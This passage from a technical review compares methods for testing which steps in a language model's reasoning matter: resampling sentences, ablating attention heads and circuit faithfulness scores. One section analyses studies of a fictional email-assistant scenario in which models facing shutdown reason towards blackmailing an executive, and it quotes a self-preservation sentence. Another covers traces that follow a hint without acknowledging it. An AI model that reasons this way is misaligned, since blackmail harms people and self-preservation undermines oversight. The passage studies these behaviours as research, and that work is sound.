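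High recovery for the RL-trained models doesn't prove that the mechanisms were already in the base model, either. With ORZ-0.5B, about 30% of the steered tokens belong to "Answer Declarations", so part of the gain may come from getting the base model to state a clear final answer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a trained steering vector in a model's last layer that works mostly by making the response more likely to start with a word like "To" or "Step". The hybrid's vectors act much earlier in the network, but some of them may still do little more than start the model on a worked solution. Repeating the experiment with the base model prompted to work step by step would show how much recovery remains.

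A base model can also have only part of a mechanism. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues used a base model's activations to compute a steering vector for backtracking. Adding the vector made the reasoning model backtrack but had no such effect on the base model. The base model apparently represents something relevant to backtracking, while the circuit that acts on it appears only after fine-tuning. A single recovery percentage can't identify this intermediate case between a purely new skill and an old one used at a better moment.

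## Resampling sentences and comparing the final answers

A score based on accuracy, such as the gap recovered, treats all wrong answers alike. Two studies from 2025 instead compare full distributions of final answers. Their main experiments change sentences in the trace, not the model's components, so neither study scores a circuit. But comparing a circuit's answers with the full model's raises the same problems of sampling and interpretation.

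### Replacing one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much a single sentence influences the final answer. They cut a trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, so each rollout starts with a new sentence in its place. They run another 100 rollouts from just after the original sentence and compare the final answers of the two sets. Because the model writes everything after the cut, the comparison includes the sentence's effects through later text, which forced answering misses.

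Sometimes T repeats S in other words, and that rollout reveals little about what happens without S. Bogdan and colleagues therefore use an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors that point in similar directions if their meanings are similar. They keep only the rollouts where the cosine similarity between S and T is below 0.8, the median in their data. *Counterfactual importance* is then

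importance(S) = KL( answers after a different T ‖ answers after S )

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first of these is a zero, so the right answer is 19. Suppose that S proposes converting the number to decimal first, and that 40 of the 100 replacement sentences propose something else. With invented figures, the answers might be:

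| Final answer | After S (100 rollouts) | After a different T (40 rollouts) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 70% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 50% |
| 18 | 5% | 10% |

The importance of S is

0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) ≈ 0.19 nats

If the other 60 rollouts, where T also proposes the conversion, have the same distribution of answers as S, the shares across all 100 are 58%, 35% and 7%, and the score without the filter is 0.03 nats. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the unfiltered score may overestimate the importance of sentences the model tends to repeat, but here it underestimates the importance of S by a factor of six.

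### Zero counts and small samples

Now suppose that none of the 100 rollouts after S gives the answer 18, and that 75 give 19. The last term becomes 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0), which is infinite, even though the true probability of 18 after S may be 1% or 2%. (An answer that appears only after S causes no such trouble, because its term is zero.)

The usual fix is to add a small number to every count, but the score then depends on that number. Adding 1 to each count gives 0.36 nats, and adding 0.01 gives 0.79. Neither study reports how it handles zeros.

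Small samples also push the score up. If S has no effect at all, the two sets of answers still differ by chance, and KL divergence is never negative, so these chance differences can't cancel out. With k possible answers and samples of n and m rollouts, a sentence with no effect scores on average roughly

(k − 1) / 2 × (1/n + 1/m)

For three possible answers and samples of 40 and 100, this is 0.035 nats, well below the 0.19 in the example. With 10 rollouts where T differs, it rises to 0.11. With ten possible answers and 40 such rollouts, it is 0.16, almost as large as the effect in the example. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when fewer than about ten replacements differ from S.

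The score also doesn't show whether a sentence made correct answers more or less common. A sentence with the opposite effect, lowering the share of correct answers from 70% to 40%, would score 0.18 nats. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. They prefer a step's *advantage*, which is the change in the probability of the trace's original answer once the model has written that step. In one geometry problem, the model began two steps with "Alternatively, maybe" and suspected an error in both. The first step had no effect on that probability, while the second, in which the model found a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

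Advantage is useful for finding which step solved the problem. But shifts among wrong answers also matter when we evaluate a claim about a circuit, because a faithful circuit should make the same mistakes as the model in the same proportions.

Du and colleagues also calculate that comparing 50 rollouts with 50 others reliably detects only a change of about 28 percentage points or more in the worst case, and that detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 rollouts on each side. By the same formula, the 100 rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues use can detect a change of about 20 points.

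Du and colleagues reduce the number of rollouts needed per step by pooling neighbouring steps. They assume that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, so 25 steps at the same level, with 50 rollouts each, provide 1,250 rollouts for estimating that level. They count a step as consequential if there is at least a 95% chance that its jump exceeds 10 points. But in simulated traces where the probability climbed gradually over five steps, the method attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that 4–13% of real traces contain some kind of gradual climb.

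### Which sentences mattered

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on ten mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. On an easier problem, nearly every rollout would give the same answer, so no sentence could score highly. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, averaging 144 sentences, and left out the part of each trace after the answer settled.

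A language model sorted the sentences into eight types. Sentences that set a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that begin to backtrack, had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower. With forced answers, calculations had the largest effect, as expected from a method that shows only when the answer becomes available. An 8-billion-parameter distilled model gave similar results.

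Small-sample bias probably doesn't explain the high scores for plans. When the model replaces a calculation, it usually writes a similar one, so calculations have fewer usable rollouts than plans, and the bias should inflate their scores more.

In the binary-digits problem, the most important sentence was the proposal to convert the number to decimal. Before that sentence, the model had been on course to answer 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, had been declining for several sentences. Bogdan and colleagues list five of the replacements the model wrote for it. Two led to a correct answer, and both also proposed converting the number. The three that failed were vaguer or dealt with individual digits.

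Du and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in Qwen3-1.7B. When it reasoned at length and answered correctly, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the steps that most often mattered. That model is much smaller, and the researchers scored paragraphs without filtering out similar replacements, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. If continuations average half the length of the whole trace, scoring every sentence of an average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' data takes about 30 million tokens. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also criticizes the amount of compute resampling takes, and notes that resampling is less local than masking one sentence because it also changes the later text.

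### Heads that attend to a few sentences

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads connected with the important sentences. They found that some heads, which they call *receiver heads*, direct most of their long-range attention to a few earlier sentences. They ranked all 1,920 heads by the kurtosis of their attention, which is high when a few sentences receive much more attention than the rest. The top heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. However, a sentence's receiver-head score correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences under resampling (average rank correlation 0.22).

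To test whether these heads matter for the answer, the researchers ablated them and sampled 16 responses to each of 32 problems. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads in each layer. The unaltered model was right 64.1% of the time.

| Heads ablated | Receiver heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512, the gap of about 10 points between receiver and control heads was significant (p = 0.02). This is better evidence than many ablation results, because the researchers selected the heads by their attention, not their effect on answers, and compared the two conditions problem by problem. But removing the control heads caused a 27-point drop, so most of the damage came from losing a quarter of the heads in those layers rather than from losing receiver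 heads in particular.

Bogdan and colleagues suggest that so many heads have to be removed because a long trace gives the model many chances to correct its errors. That is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that many of the heads did little in the first place. The experiment also measured only accuracy. Comparing the distribution of final answers for each problem, using the same 512 responses per condition, would have shown whether the altered model made its usual mistakes more often or made new ones.

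In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured the change in the model's predictions for each later sentence. This isolates the sentence's direct effects. The results agreed with resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. The correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have less text between them to carry an indirect effect.

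### When a removed idea comes back

A sentence can be necessary and still score zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. If the model can reach the right answer from any point, removing the step that computes one part of the expression doesn't change the final answer, because the model will work that part out anyway. Counterfactual importance has the same problem, since its filter checks only the sentence that directly replaces S, and the model may redo the step in a later sentence.

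In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by tracking whether the idea returns. They resample from S and look for a sentence in the new text with a similar meaning. If they find one, they resample from that sentence, and they repeat this until no similar sentence appears or they reach a maximum number of rounds. The number of rounds the idea survives is its *resilience*.

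They then define a stricter measure, which they call *counterfactual++ importance*. It has the same formula as before, but uses only rollouts in which nothing resembling S appears anywhere after the cut:

importance++(S) = KL( answers when the idea never returns ‖ answers after S )

Suppose a model is deciding whether to blackmail someone, and sentence S in its reasoning proposes a threat. The model blackmails in 80% of rollouts that continue from S. When S is resampled, the model returns to the idea in 90 of 100 rollouts and blackmails in 80% of those. In the other 10, the idea never returns and the model blackmails once. The overall rate after resampling is therefore 73%. Even if every replacement sentence differs from S, the ordinary importance of S is only about 0.01 nats. The stricter importance uses only the 10 rollouts where the idea never returns, so it compares 10% with 80% and is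 about 1.15 nats.

The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it selects rollouts by what happens after the cut. A model that never mentions a threat is very unlikely to carry one out, so a high score for a sentence that states the plan is partly a result of the definition. The rollouts without the idea may also differ in other ways, for example because the model was already following another line of thought.

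### Decisions about blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario that Anthropic researchers had devised. The model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Macar's team tested four reasoning models: two from Alibaba's Qwen family, DeepSeek's R1 and a Llama-based Nemotron model from Nvidia. For each model, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

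Ordinary importance was fairly even across sentence types, but scores on the stricter measure differed more, with plans scoring highest. Self-preservation statements, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, lasting only about one to four rounds. They scored about 0.001 to 0.003 nats on the stricter measure. For a choice between two outcomes near 50%, 0.002 nats corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Adding self-preservation sentences to the trace also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

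These figures are surprisingly small. By the formula above, two samples of 100 rollouts from the same two-outcome distribution would differ by about 0.01 nats on average. Either the outcomes hardly varied around these sentences, or the calculation pooled or smoothed the counts in a way the paper doesn't describe. The exact values therefore mean little. The comparison with plans is more informative, but part of that contrast comes from the definition, since a model can blackmail someone without mentioning its own survival.

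Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether the models try to preserve themselves. Resampling tests the effect of a written sentence. If an internal state inclined a model towards survival and led it to look for leverage, deleting the sentence about survival would leave that state in place.

### Sentences the model would write itself

The same study tested whether it matters how a researcher edits the text. An edit is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. To deter blackmail, the researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or another reason to hesitate. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models' traces or from the same model in another context. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those with the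 intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. A second scenario, in which the model might report the executive's affair to others, gave similar results.

The difference was smaller in the text just after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan after 67% of on-policy sentences, compared with 62–65% of off-policy ones. It ignored 11% of the on-policy sentences and 25–28% of the off-policy ones. Macar and colleagues suggest in their 2026 conference slides for *Thought Branches* that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it.

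Another possible reason is that the sampled sentences are more specific. A typical handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." In one of the paper's examples, the model had just imagined someone using the executive's passcode, and the sampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", which is a relevant objection to that idea. A fairer comparison would use equally relevant handwritten sentences. The researchers also tested insertions written by a program with access to the model's token probabilities, and these were still less effective than sampled sentences. This suggests that making a sentence more probable isn't enough, but relevance could still explain some of the difference.

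The advantage of on-policy text also depends on the task. On mathematics problems, the model changed its plan after 65% of handwritten sentences and ignored 9%, while it changed its plan after 55% of sampled sentences and ignored 32%. But the sampled sentences had a slightly higher average rating for local effect, 3.84 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Macar and colleagues suspect that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

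### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

*Transplant resampling* separates an influence in the prompt from its effect on the text. Macar and colleagues gave the 14B distilled R1 model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points over 100 attempts. For each, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then

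1. cut the trace after its first sentence, its second, and so on;
2. placed each partial trace after the same question without the hint;
3. let the model continue 100 times and counted the hinted answers.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the partial trace got longer, without a jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*, meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices.

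In the two-by-two design, this measures a through-text effect, because the model continues the trace without the hint in its context. Measuring the hint's direct effect would require keeping the partial trace fixed and comparing continuations with and without the hint.

The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study included only traces that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose the model answers B in 25% of attempts without a hint. If a researcher kept only those attempts and cut them the same way, the share of B answers would also climb, from 25% at the start to nearly 100% at the end. Some of the 40 curves may have risen for this reason. The study lacks a control set of traces that reached the same wrong answer without the hint. If the hint works by accumulating small biases, the hinted traces should differ from the control traces, perhaps in where the rise begins. Using all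 hinted traces, whatever their answer, would also remove the selection.

To study another kind of hidden influence, the researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 traces and resampled only once from each sentence. One rollout gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences from different traces and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" within each group. Because the decision had only two possible outcomes, they could use a signed difference and avoid the problems of KL divergence.

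Across the eight résumés, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of "yes" by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Comparing a sentence's presence with the final decision, without resampling, would be misleading. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but the earlier text had already determined the decision, and the sentence itself had a tiny effect. Pooling across traces could also help with circuits, because an ablation that makes a certain kind of sentence rarer might have too small an effect to detect in any one trace.

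### Mapping many rollouts as a graph

Two models can give the same final answers by different routes. *SliceGraph* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) maps these routes by combining 64 rollouts of one problem into a graph. Each node is a segment of 256 tokens, represented by the set of MLP neurons that were most active in it. The similarity of two segments is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. *SliceGraph* connects two segments if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. It then groups correct rollouts that pass through similar regions of the graph into *process families*.

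The study covered 318 problems and three models, with one graph for each problem and model, or 954 in total. In 85.5% of the graphs, correct rollouts with the same answer fell into more than one family. People then compared pairs of rollouts without knowing their families. When both rollouts came from the same family, they judged the strategy to be the same in 94.4% of the clear cases, but they saw a different strategy in only 47.6% of pairs from different families. The grouping is therefore finer than most readers would make, and the 85.5% figure overstates how often a model has two recognizably different solutions.

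A circuit might reproduce the model's answers but lose one of the model's routes to them. To detect that, a researcher could compare how many rollouts take each route before and after the ablation. But Chen and colleagues define routes by activations, which the ablation alters, so the altered model might appear to take a new route while writing the same solution. Defining routes by text would avoid this, but when they built the graphs from sentence embeddings, only 21 of the 954 had a usable structure.

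### From sentences to attention heads

Macar and colleagues compare transplanting part of a trace to activation patching, because both copy something from one run into another. In their slides, they advise thinking of sentences "as replacing intermediate activations". The analogy is useful, but it holds better for some problems than for others.

An idea that returns after a researcher deletes it from the trace resembles the backup name movers in the names circuit. Both make whatever was removed look unimportant, which complicates any test of completeness. When a researcher ablates a head during free generation, other heads may take over within the same forward pass, or the model may write a worse sentence and correct it later. Scoring the next token on a fixed trace would help distinguish these two kinds of recovery. If ablation changes this prediction but not the final answers under free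 generation, the later text has probably made up for the loss.

Resilience is harder to transfer to circuits. A researcher can recognize a returning idea because the new sentence resembles the old one, but a backup head may sit in another layer and produce quite different activations, so no simple similarity score will identify it. The researcher has to ablate more heads and see whether the behaviour breaks, as in the greedy search on the names circuit.

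Ablations have a problem similar to that of off-policy edits, since they can push activations outside their normal range. But the two seem to err in opposite directions. In the blackmail scenario, the model often ignored text it wouldn't have written, so handwritten edits underestimated how much the reasoning mattered. Unusual activations are more likely to break the model, which makes a component look more important than it is. Zeroing a few trivia heads left a 1.5B model unable to solve anything, and when Hu and colleagues reversed features at full strength, the text became incoherent.

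Researchers can avoid off-policy edits to sentences by resampling, but they can't resample an attention head's output in the same way. At any point in a trace, the model defines a probability for every possible next sentence, so a researcher can draw a natural replacement. A head's output is fixed once the text is fixed, so there is no distribution to draw from. The researcher can take the head's output from another text, but combining it with the current activations may create a state that no text would produce. Resampling the earlier text would give the head a natural new output, but it would also change every other head's output.

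The two methods could still work together. Once resampling has identified an important sentence, such as the proposal to convert to decimal, a researcher could ablate some heads only while the model writes that sentence, then have the full model continue from the resulting text. The ablation could then affect the answer only through the words of that sentence. In the earlier example, the full model proposed the conversion in 60% of rollouts, and its answer was correct 70% of the time with the proposal and 40% without it. If the ablation cut the proposals to 30% of rollouts, accuracy would fall from 58% to 49%. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 480 rollouts per condition, but detecting the fall in proposals would take only about 40 sampled sentences per condition.

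## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality redefined for whole traces

The experiments above differ in what they altered, which outcomes they scored, and whether they let the model write its own text. The table compares them by the kind of evidence they provide. As before, *sufficiency* tests supply a part and *necessity* tests remove it. A *specificity* test checks whether removing the part leaves other behaviours intact, or whether removing parts found for other tasks does less damage.

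| Study | What the researchers altered | Trace | What they scored | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Activations at one token and layer | Fixed | Logit difference of the answer | Sufficiency |
| Ye and colleagues | One written step | Fixed | Margin of the right answer | Necessity |
| Scalena and colleagues | Length of the trace | Fixed | Confidence in a forced answer | Sufficiency |
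| Nguyen and colleagues | Heads for three kinds of choice | Free | Correct steps, final answers | Necessity, some specificity |
| Dura and colleagues | Heads, by patching | Fixed | First answer token | Sufficiency |
| Dura and colleagues | Heads, by zeroing | Free | Accuracy | Necessity, specificity |
| Park and colleagues | Heads | Free | Accuracy | Necessity, specificity |
| Senthil Kumar | Activations on the prompt | Free | Whether the response met an instruction | Sufficiency |
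| Li, Yang and colleagues | A direction for the right answer | Free | Changed answers | Necessity |
| Hu and colleagues | All MLP blocks | Free | Accuracy, length, loops | Sufficiency |
| Hu and colleagues | Hesitation features | Free | Rate of "wait", length, accuracy | Sufficiency, necessity |
| Venhoff and colleagues, 2025 | Steering vectors | Free | Labelled behaviours | Sufficiency, necessity |
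| Venhoff and colleagues, 2026 | Vectors added to a base model | Free | Accuracy gap recovered | Sufficiency |
| Bogdan and colleagues | One sentence | Free after the cut | Final-answer distribution | Necessity |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Receiver heads | Free | Accuracy | Necessity |
| Macar and colleagues | One idea | Free after the cut | Distribution of decisions | Necessity |

A direct test of circuit faithfulness would require keeping a circuit inside a reasoning model, ablating everything outside it, and generating a trace with the circuit. None of these studies did this. Hu and colleagues' replacement model comes closest, but it keeps all the attention heads and all the ordinary model's MLP blocks.

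Several of the necessity tests used random components as a control. Li and Subramani turn this comparison into a score:

necessity = (A_random − A_circuit) / A_full

A_full is the intact model's accuracy, and A_circuit is its accuracy with the circuit removed. A_random is its accuracy with a random set of the same size removed, drawn from outside the circuit with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. With Dura and colleagues' counts, the selected heads score (12 − 0) / 21, or 0.57, on problems with written reasoning and (11 − 3) / 11, or 0.73, on bare equations. With only 32 problems, the difference between the two scores means little, but the scores are no evidence that the heads are specific to reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues' 512 receiver heads score only 0.15, although removing them cut accuracy by more than half.

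### The three scores with a function of the trace

The logit difference assigns a number to a single prediction. To score a trace, let f be a function that assigns a number to a complete text y. It could be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the text's length, or the number of times it contains "wait". The average logit difference then gives way to an expected value:

F(C) = E_x E_{y ∼ P_C(· | x)} [ f(y) ]

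The inner average is over the texts that the circuit writes for prompt x, and the outer one is over prompts. With this F, the three standard criteria keep their form:

- **Faithfulness** is (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).
- **Completeness** requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality** requires that, for every component v in the circuit, some set K of other components makes |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| large.

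This directly extends the single-token definitions. No published version seems to exist, so nobody has shown how well these scores work in practice. Each score has a problem that didn't arise in the names task.

Faithfulness is hard to score on whole traces because the baseline is the empty circuit. A fully ablated model can't write usable text, so its accuracy is practically zero and the score reduces to the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. If the metric is length, the score can depend on an arbitrary token limit. Suppose the full model averages 8,000 tokens, the circuit averages 10,000, and the empty circuit repeats one token until it reaches the limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, faithfulness is 6,000 / 8,000, or 75%. With a limit of 32,000, it is 22,000 / 24,000, or 92%, although the circuit's texts are the same. A better baseline is a model that still writes fluently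 but lacks the behaviour, such as Hu and colleagues' hybrid without adapters.

Completeness has a different weakness. If removing a subset K breaks both the circuit and the model, both score zero and the gap between them disappears. Park and colleagues' 1.5B model solved nothing without a few trivia heads, so any K containing those heads would pass the test automatically. Researchers should count only subsets whose removal leaves the circuit or the model able to write usable text.

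For minimality, a "large" change must exceed the sampling error. Wang and colleagues accepted heads that changed the logit difference by about 1%. Detecting a one-percentage-point change in accuracy near 50% would take about 39,000 rollouts per condition, according to the formula used earlier for benchmark scores.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Even an exact value of F can hide a mismatch. Suppose that the full model gives the right answer to a problem in 70% of rollouts, one wrong answer in 20% and another in 10%. The circuit gives the right answer in 70% too, but the first wrong answer in 10% and the second in 20%. Their accuracies are identical, so the circuit's faithfulness is exactly 1. The KL divergence between their answers is

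0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.2) ≈ 0.07 nats

Averaging this divergence over problems gives a stricter score, which is zero only if the circuit gives each answer as often as the model does. But it has the same sampling problems as the sentence-importance scores. With 16 rollouts from each system and three possible answers, the estimated divergence between two identical systems would average roughly 0.12 nats, more than the true divergence in this example. Researchers can measure this bias by comparing two separate sets of rollouts from the full model, and subtract it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite even when a sample misses an answer, and here it is about 0.017 nats.

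### Agreement on mistakes

Tests on single-token answers show how much an average can hide. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* measures how often a circuit picks the same candidate answer as the model, and reports two rates:

- A_ok, the rate of agreement on prompts that the model answers correctly;
- A_err, the rate of agreement on prompts that the model answers wrongly, where the circuit must give the same wrong answer.

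With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' names circuit had a normalized faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The model got fewer than 1% of the prompts wrong, so its mistakes hardly affected the average. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the mistakes.

The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain this. On a set of hard science questions, 38% of the examples used to find a circuit in Google's Gemma 2 2B were mistakes. A circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80% of the model's correct answers but only 54% of its wrong ones. Part of the difference arises because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80% of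 all correct answers, but on only 47% of the correct answers that were as close as the mistakes, compared with 55% of the mistakes. In the names task, however, a gap remained even when the correct answers were as close as the mistakes.

Mistakes that the model makes but the circuit doesn't reproduce can also reveal missing parts of the circuit. The researchers added 63 attention heads, each at a specific position, to the names circuit. On new prompts, error agreement rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind typically raised error agreement to only 29%. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant. When the researchers replaced what these heads read from an object such as "bone" with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit returned to the right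 name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. The original circuit had left out the object's influence, which the average logit difference didn't detect.

The two rates should always appear together. For a circuit that completes Python documentation, the gap between them was 41 points with one ablation method and 8 with another. The gap shrank mainly because agreement on correct answers dropped from 77% to 47%.

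Error agreement has to be adjusted for traces because a sampled model can give different answers to the same problem. The full model in the example above gives the correct answer 70% of the time and two wrong answers 20% and 10% of the time. If one of its rollouts is wrong, a second rollout from the same model gives the same wrong answer only 17% of the time. A rollout from the circuit that reverses the frequencies of the two wrong answers matches it 13% of the time. A perfect circuit would therefore score 17%, not 100%, so researchers would have to report the model's agreement with itself as the reference.

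A higher rate of error agreement isn't always better, because a circuit that always gave the more common wrong answer would score 67%. The divergence between answer distributions doesn't reward this, so it is the safer main score. Error agreement can then help explain where a divergence comes from.

### Measures of information flow

"Sufficiency", "completeness" and "necessity" also have published definitions for written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) applies them to chain-of-thought faithfulness, particularly to shortcuts from the prompt to the answer that bypass the trace.

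Let x be the prompt, r the trace and a the answer. Jia and colleagues define three properties:

- A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, so that the entropy H(a | r), the remaining uncertainty about the answer, is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known. The conditional mutual information I(x; a | r) is then close to zero.
- It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

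To measure sufficiency, they use the entropy of the answer under a separate reference model. For the other two properties, they compare the model's normal answer distribution, p(a | x, r), with its distribution when they block some of its attention. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt gives p(a | r), and blocking attention from the answer to the trace gives p(a | x). The measures are

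KL-DE = KL( p(a | x, r) ‖ p(a | r) )

KL-Nec = KL( p(a | x, r) ‖ p(a | x) )

DE stands for direct effect. A low KL-DE is meant to indicate that the trace is complete, and a high KL-Nec is meant to indicate that it is necessary. Suppose a hint makes the model answer B with 90% probability and A with 10%, but without attention to the prompt, it answers B with 20% probability and A with 80%. KL-DE is then 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8), or about 1.15 nats, which suggests that much of the hint's influence bypassed the trace.

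Blocking this attention doesn't completely separate the answer from the prompt. The model attended to the prompt when it computed the activations at the trace's tokens, and it can still attend to those activations when it produces the answer. They may contain information about the hint that the trace's text doesn't.

Jia and colleagues also define two gradient-based measures. Let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the embedding of token t, which is how strongly a small change in that embedding would affect the loss.

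Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)

Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the trace) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)

The formulas don't adjust for length. If every token had the same gradient, lengthening the trace would raise Grad-Nec and lower Grad-DE, even if the model used the trace in the same way.

### A necessity measure that ranked two models in the wrong order

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek's 14B distilled R1 on GPQA questions where adding a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4% of Qwen's traces were faithful, compared with 54.3% of the distilled model's.

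Qwen ranked higher on the entropy and gradient measures, as expected. Its KL-Nec value was lower, contrary to expectation, and this difference was also statistically significant. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own and rely mainly on the gradient measures.

The result doesn't establish which measure is wrong, because acknowledging a hint and needing the trace are different properties. A model could write "the professor suggests B, so I'll choose B" and still answer B if it couldn't read that sentence, since the hint is in the prompt. The trace would acknowledge the hint but be unnecessary for the answer, so a correct necessity measure should give it a low score. The judges' criterion is a better test of completeness. With only two models, a random ranking would also be correct half the time.

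KL-DE has a separate problem when the model is nearly certain of its answer. On a model trained to repair code, it rose and fell with the answer's entropy and didn't seem to track the use of shortcuts. The formula makes such instability likely. If blocking attention lowers an answer's probability from 99.9% to 1%, KL-DE is about 4.6 nats. If the probability falls to 0.01% instead, KL-DE doubles to about 9.2, although the answer is very unlikely in both cases. A score for circuits that uses KL divergence would have the same sensitivity.

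### Test cases with a known answer

Testing a measure requires a case where the correct result is known in advance. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for necessity. In its hardest task, each input token stands for one of 60 ways of rearranging five objects, and the model must work out the sequence's combined effect. The model can do this by writing the running result in its trace after each token. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so the theory predicts that without the trace, accuracy on long enough sequences falls to the guessing rate of 1 in 60.

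Small transformers trained for this task behaved as predicted. They solved sequences of every tested length, from 8 to 128 tokens, when they could use their trace, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it.

This gives a target for KL-Nec. If the model is certain of the right answer with the trace, and its average probability for that answer without the trace is 1/60, then the average KL-Nec must be at least ln 60, or about 4.1 nats, and an implementation that gives less is wrong. Researchers could also attach irrelevant text to questions that the model answers directly, where KL-Nec should be close to zero.

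He and colleagues also prove that once the trace is complete, a computation of fixed depth can read the answer from it. Any long chain of dependent steps must therefore happen while the model writes. This supports the earlier objection to scoring circuits only on finished traces. Their experiments on MATH-500 and AIME fit the result. Open reasoning models kept their accuracy when the researchers shuffled the trace's sentences, but lost it when they shuffled the tokens.

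No comparable test exists for circuit scores on long traces. Researchers could create one by giving a reasoning model a small added module that raises the logit of "Wait" after every stated result. Since they would know what the module does, they could check whether a circuit search finds it, and whether the scores show that it causes the extra hesitation and does not affect other behaviours.

### The cost of testing every component

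Suppose a researcher wants to ablate each of 500 components and score the results on 100 problems, with 16 rollouts of 8,000 tokens per problem. The total is

500 × 100 × 16 × 8,000 = 6.4 billion tokens

Five hundred components is a realistic number, since the models that Li and Subramani tested have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks. Testing all pairs of 500 components, a small step towards the set-based criteria, would take 1.6 trillion tokens. The same models have between 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons, and testing 300,000 neurons individually would take nearly 4 trillion tokens.

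The 6.4 billion tokens wouldn't give precise results either. Each component gets 1,600 rollouts, enough to detect a change of about 5 points in accuracy, or a somewhat smaller one with pairing. Testing 500 components at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 25 false alarms if none of them mattered. The three main ways to reduce the compute all work less well on long traces.

### Screening with gradients

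The first approach is to rank all components with gradients and use rollouts only for the most promising ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* searched for missing heads by using gradients to choose candidates from more than 3,500 possible additions, then testing them with exact interventions. If screening reduced 500 components to 20, the rollouts would take 256 million tokens instead of 6.4 billion.

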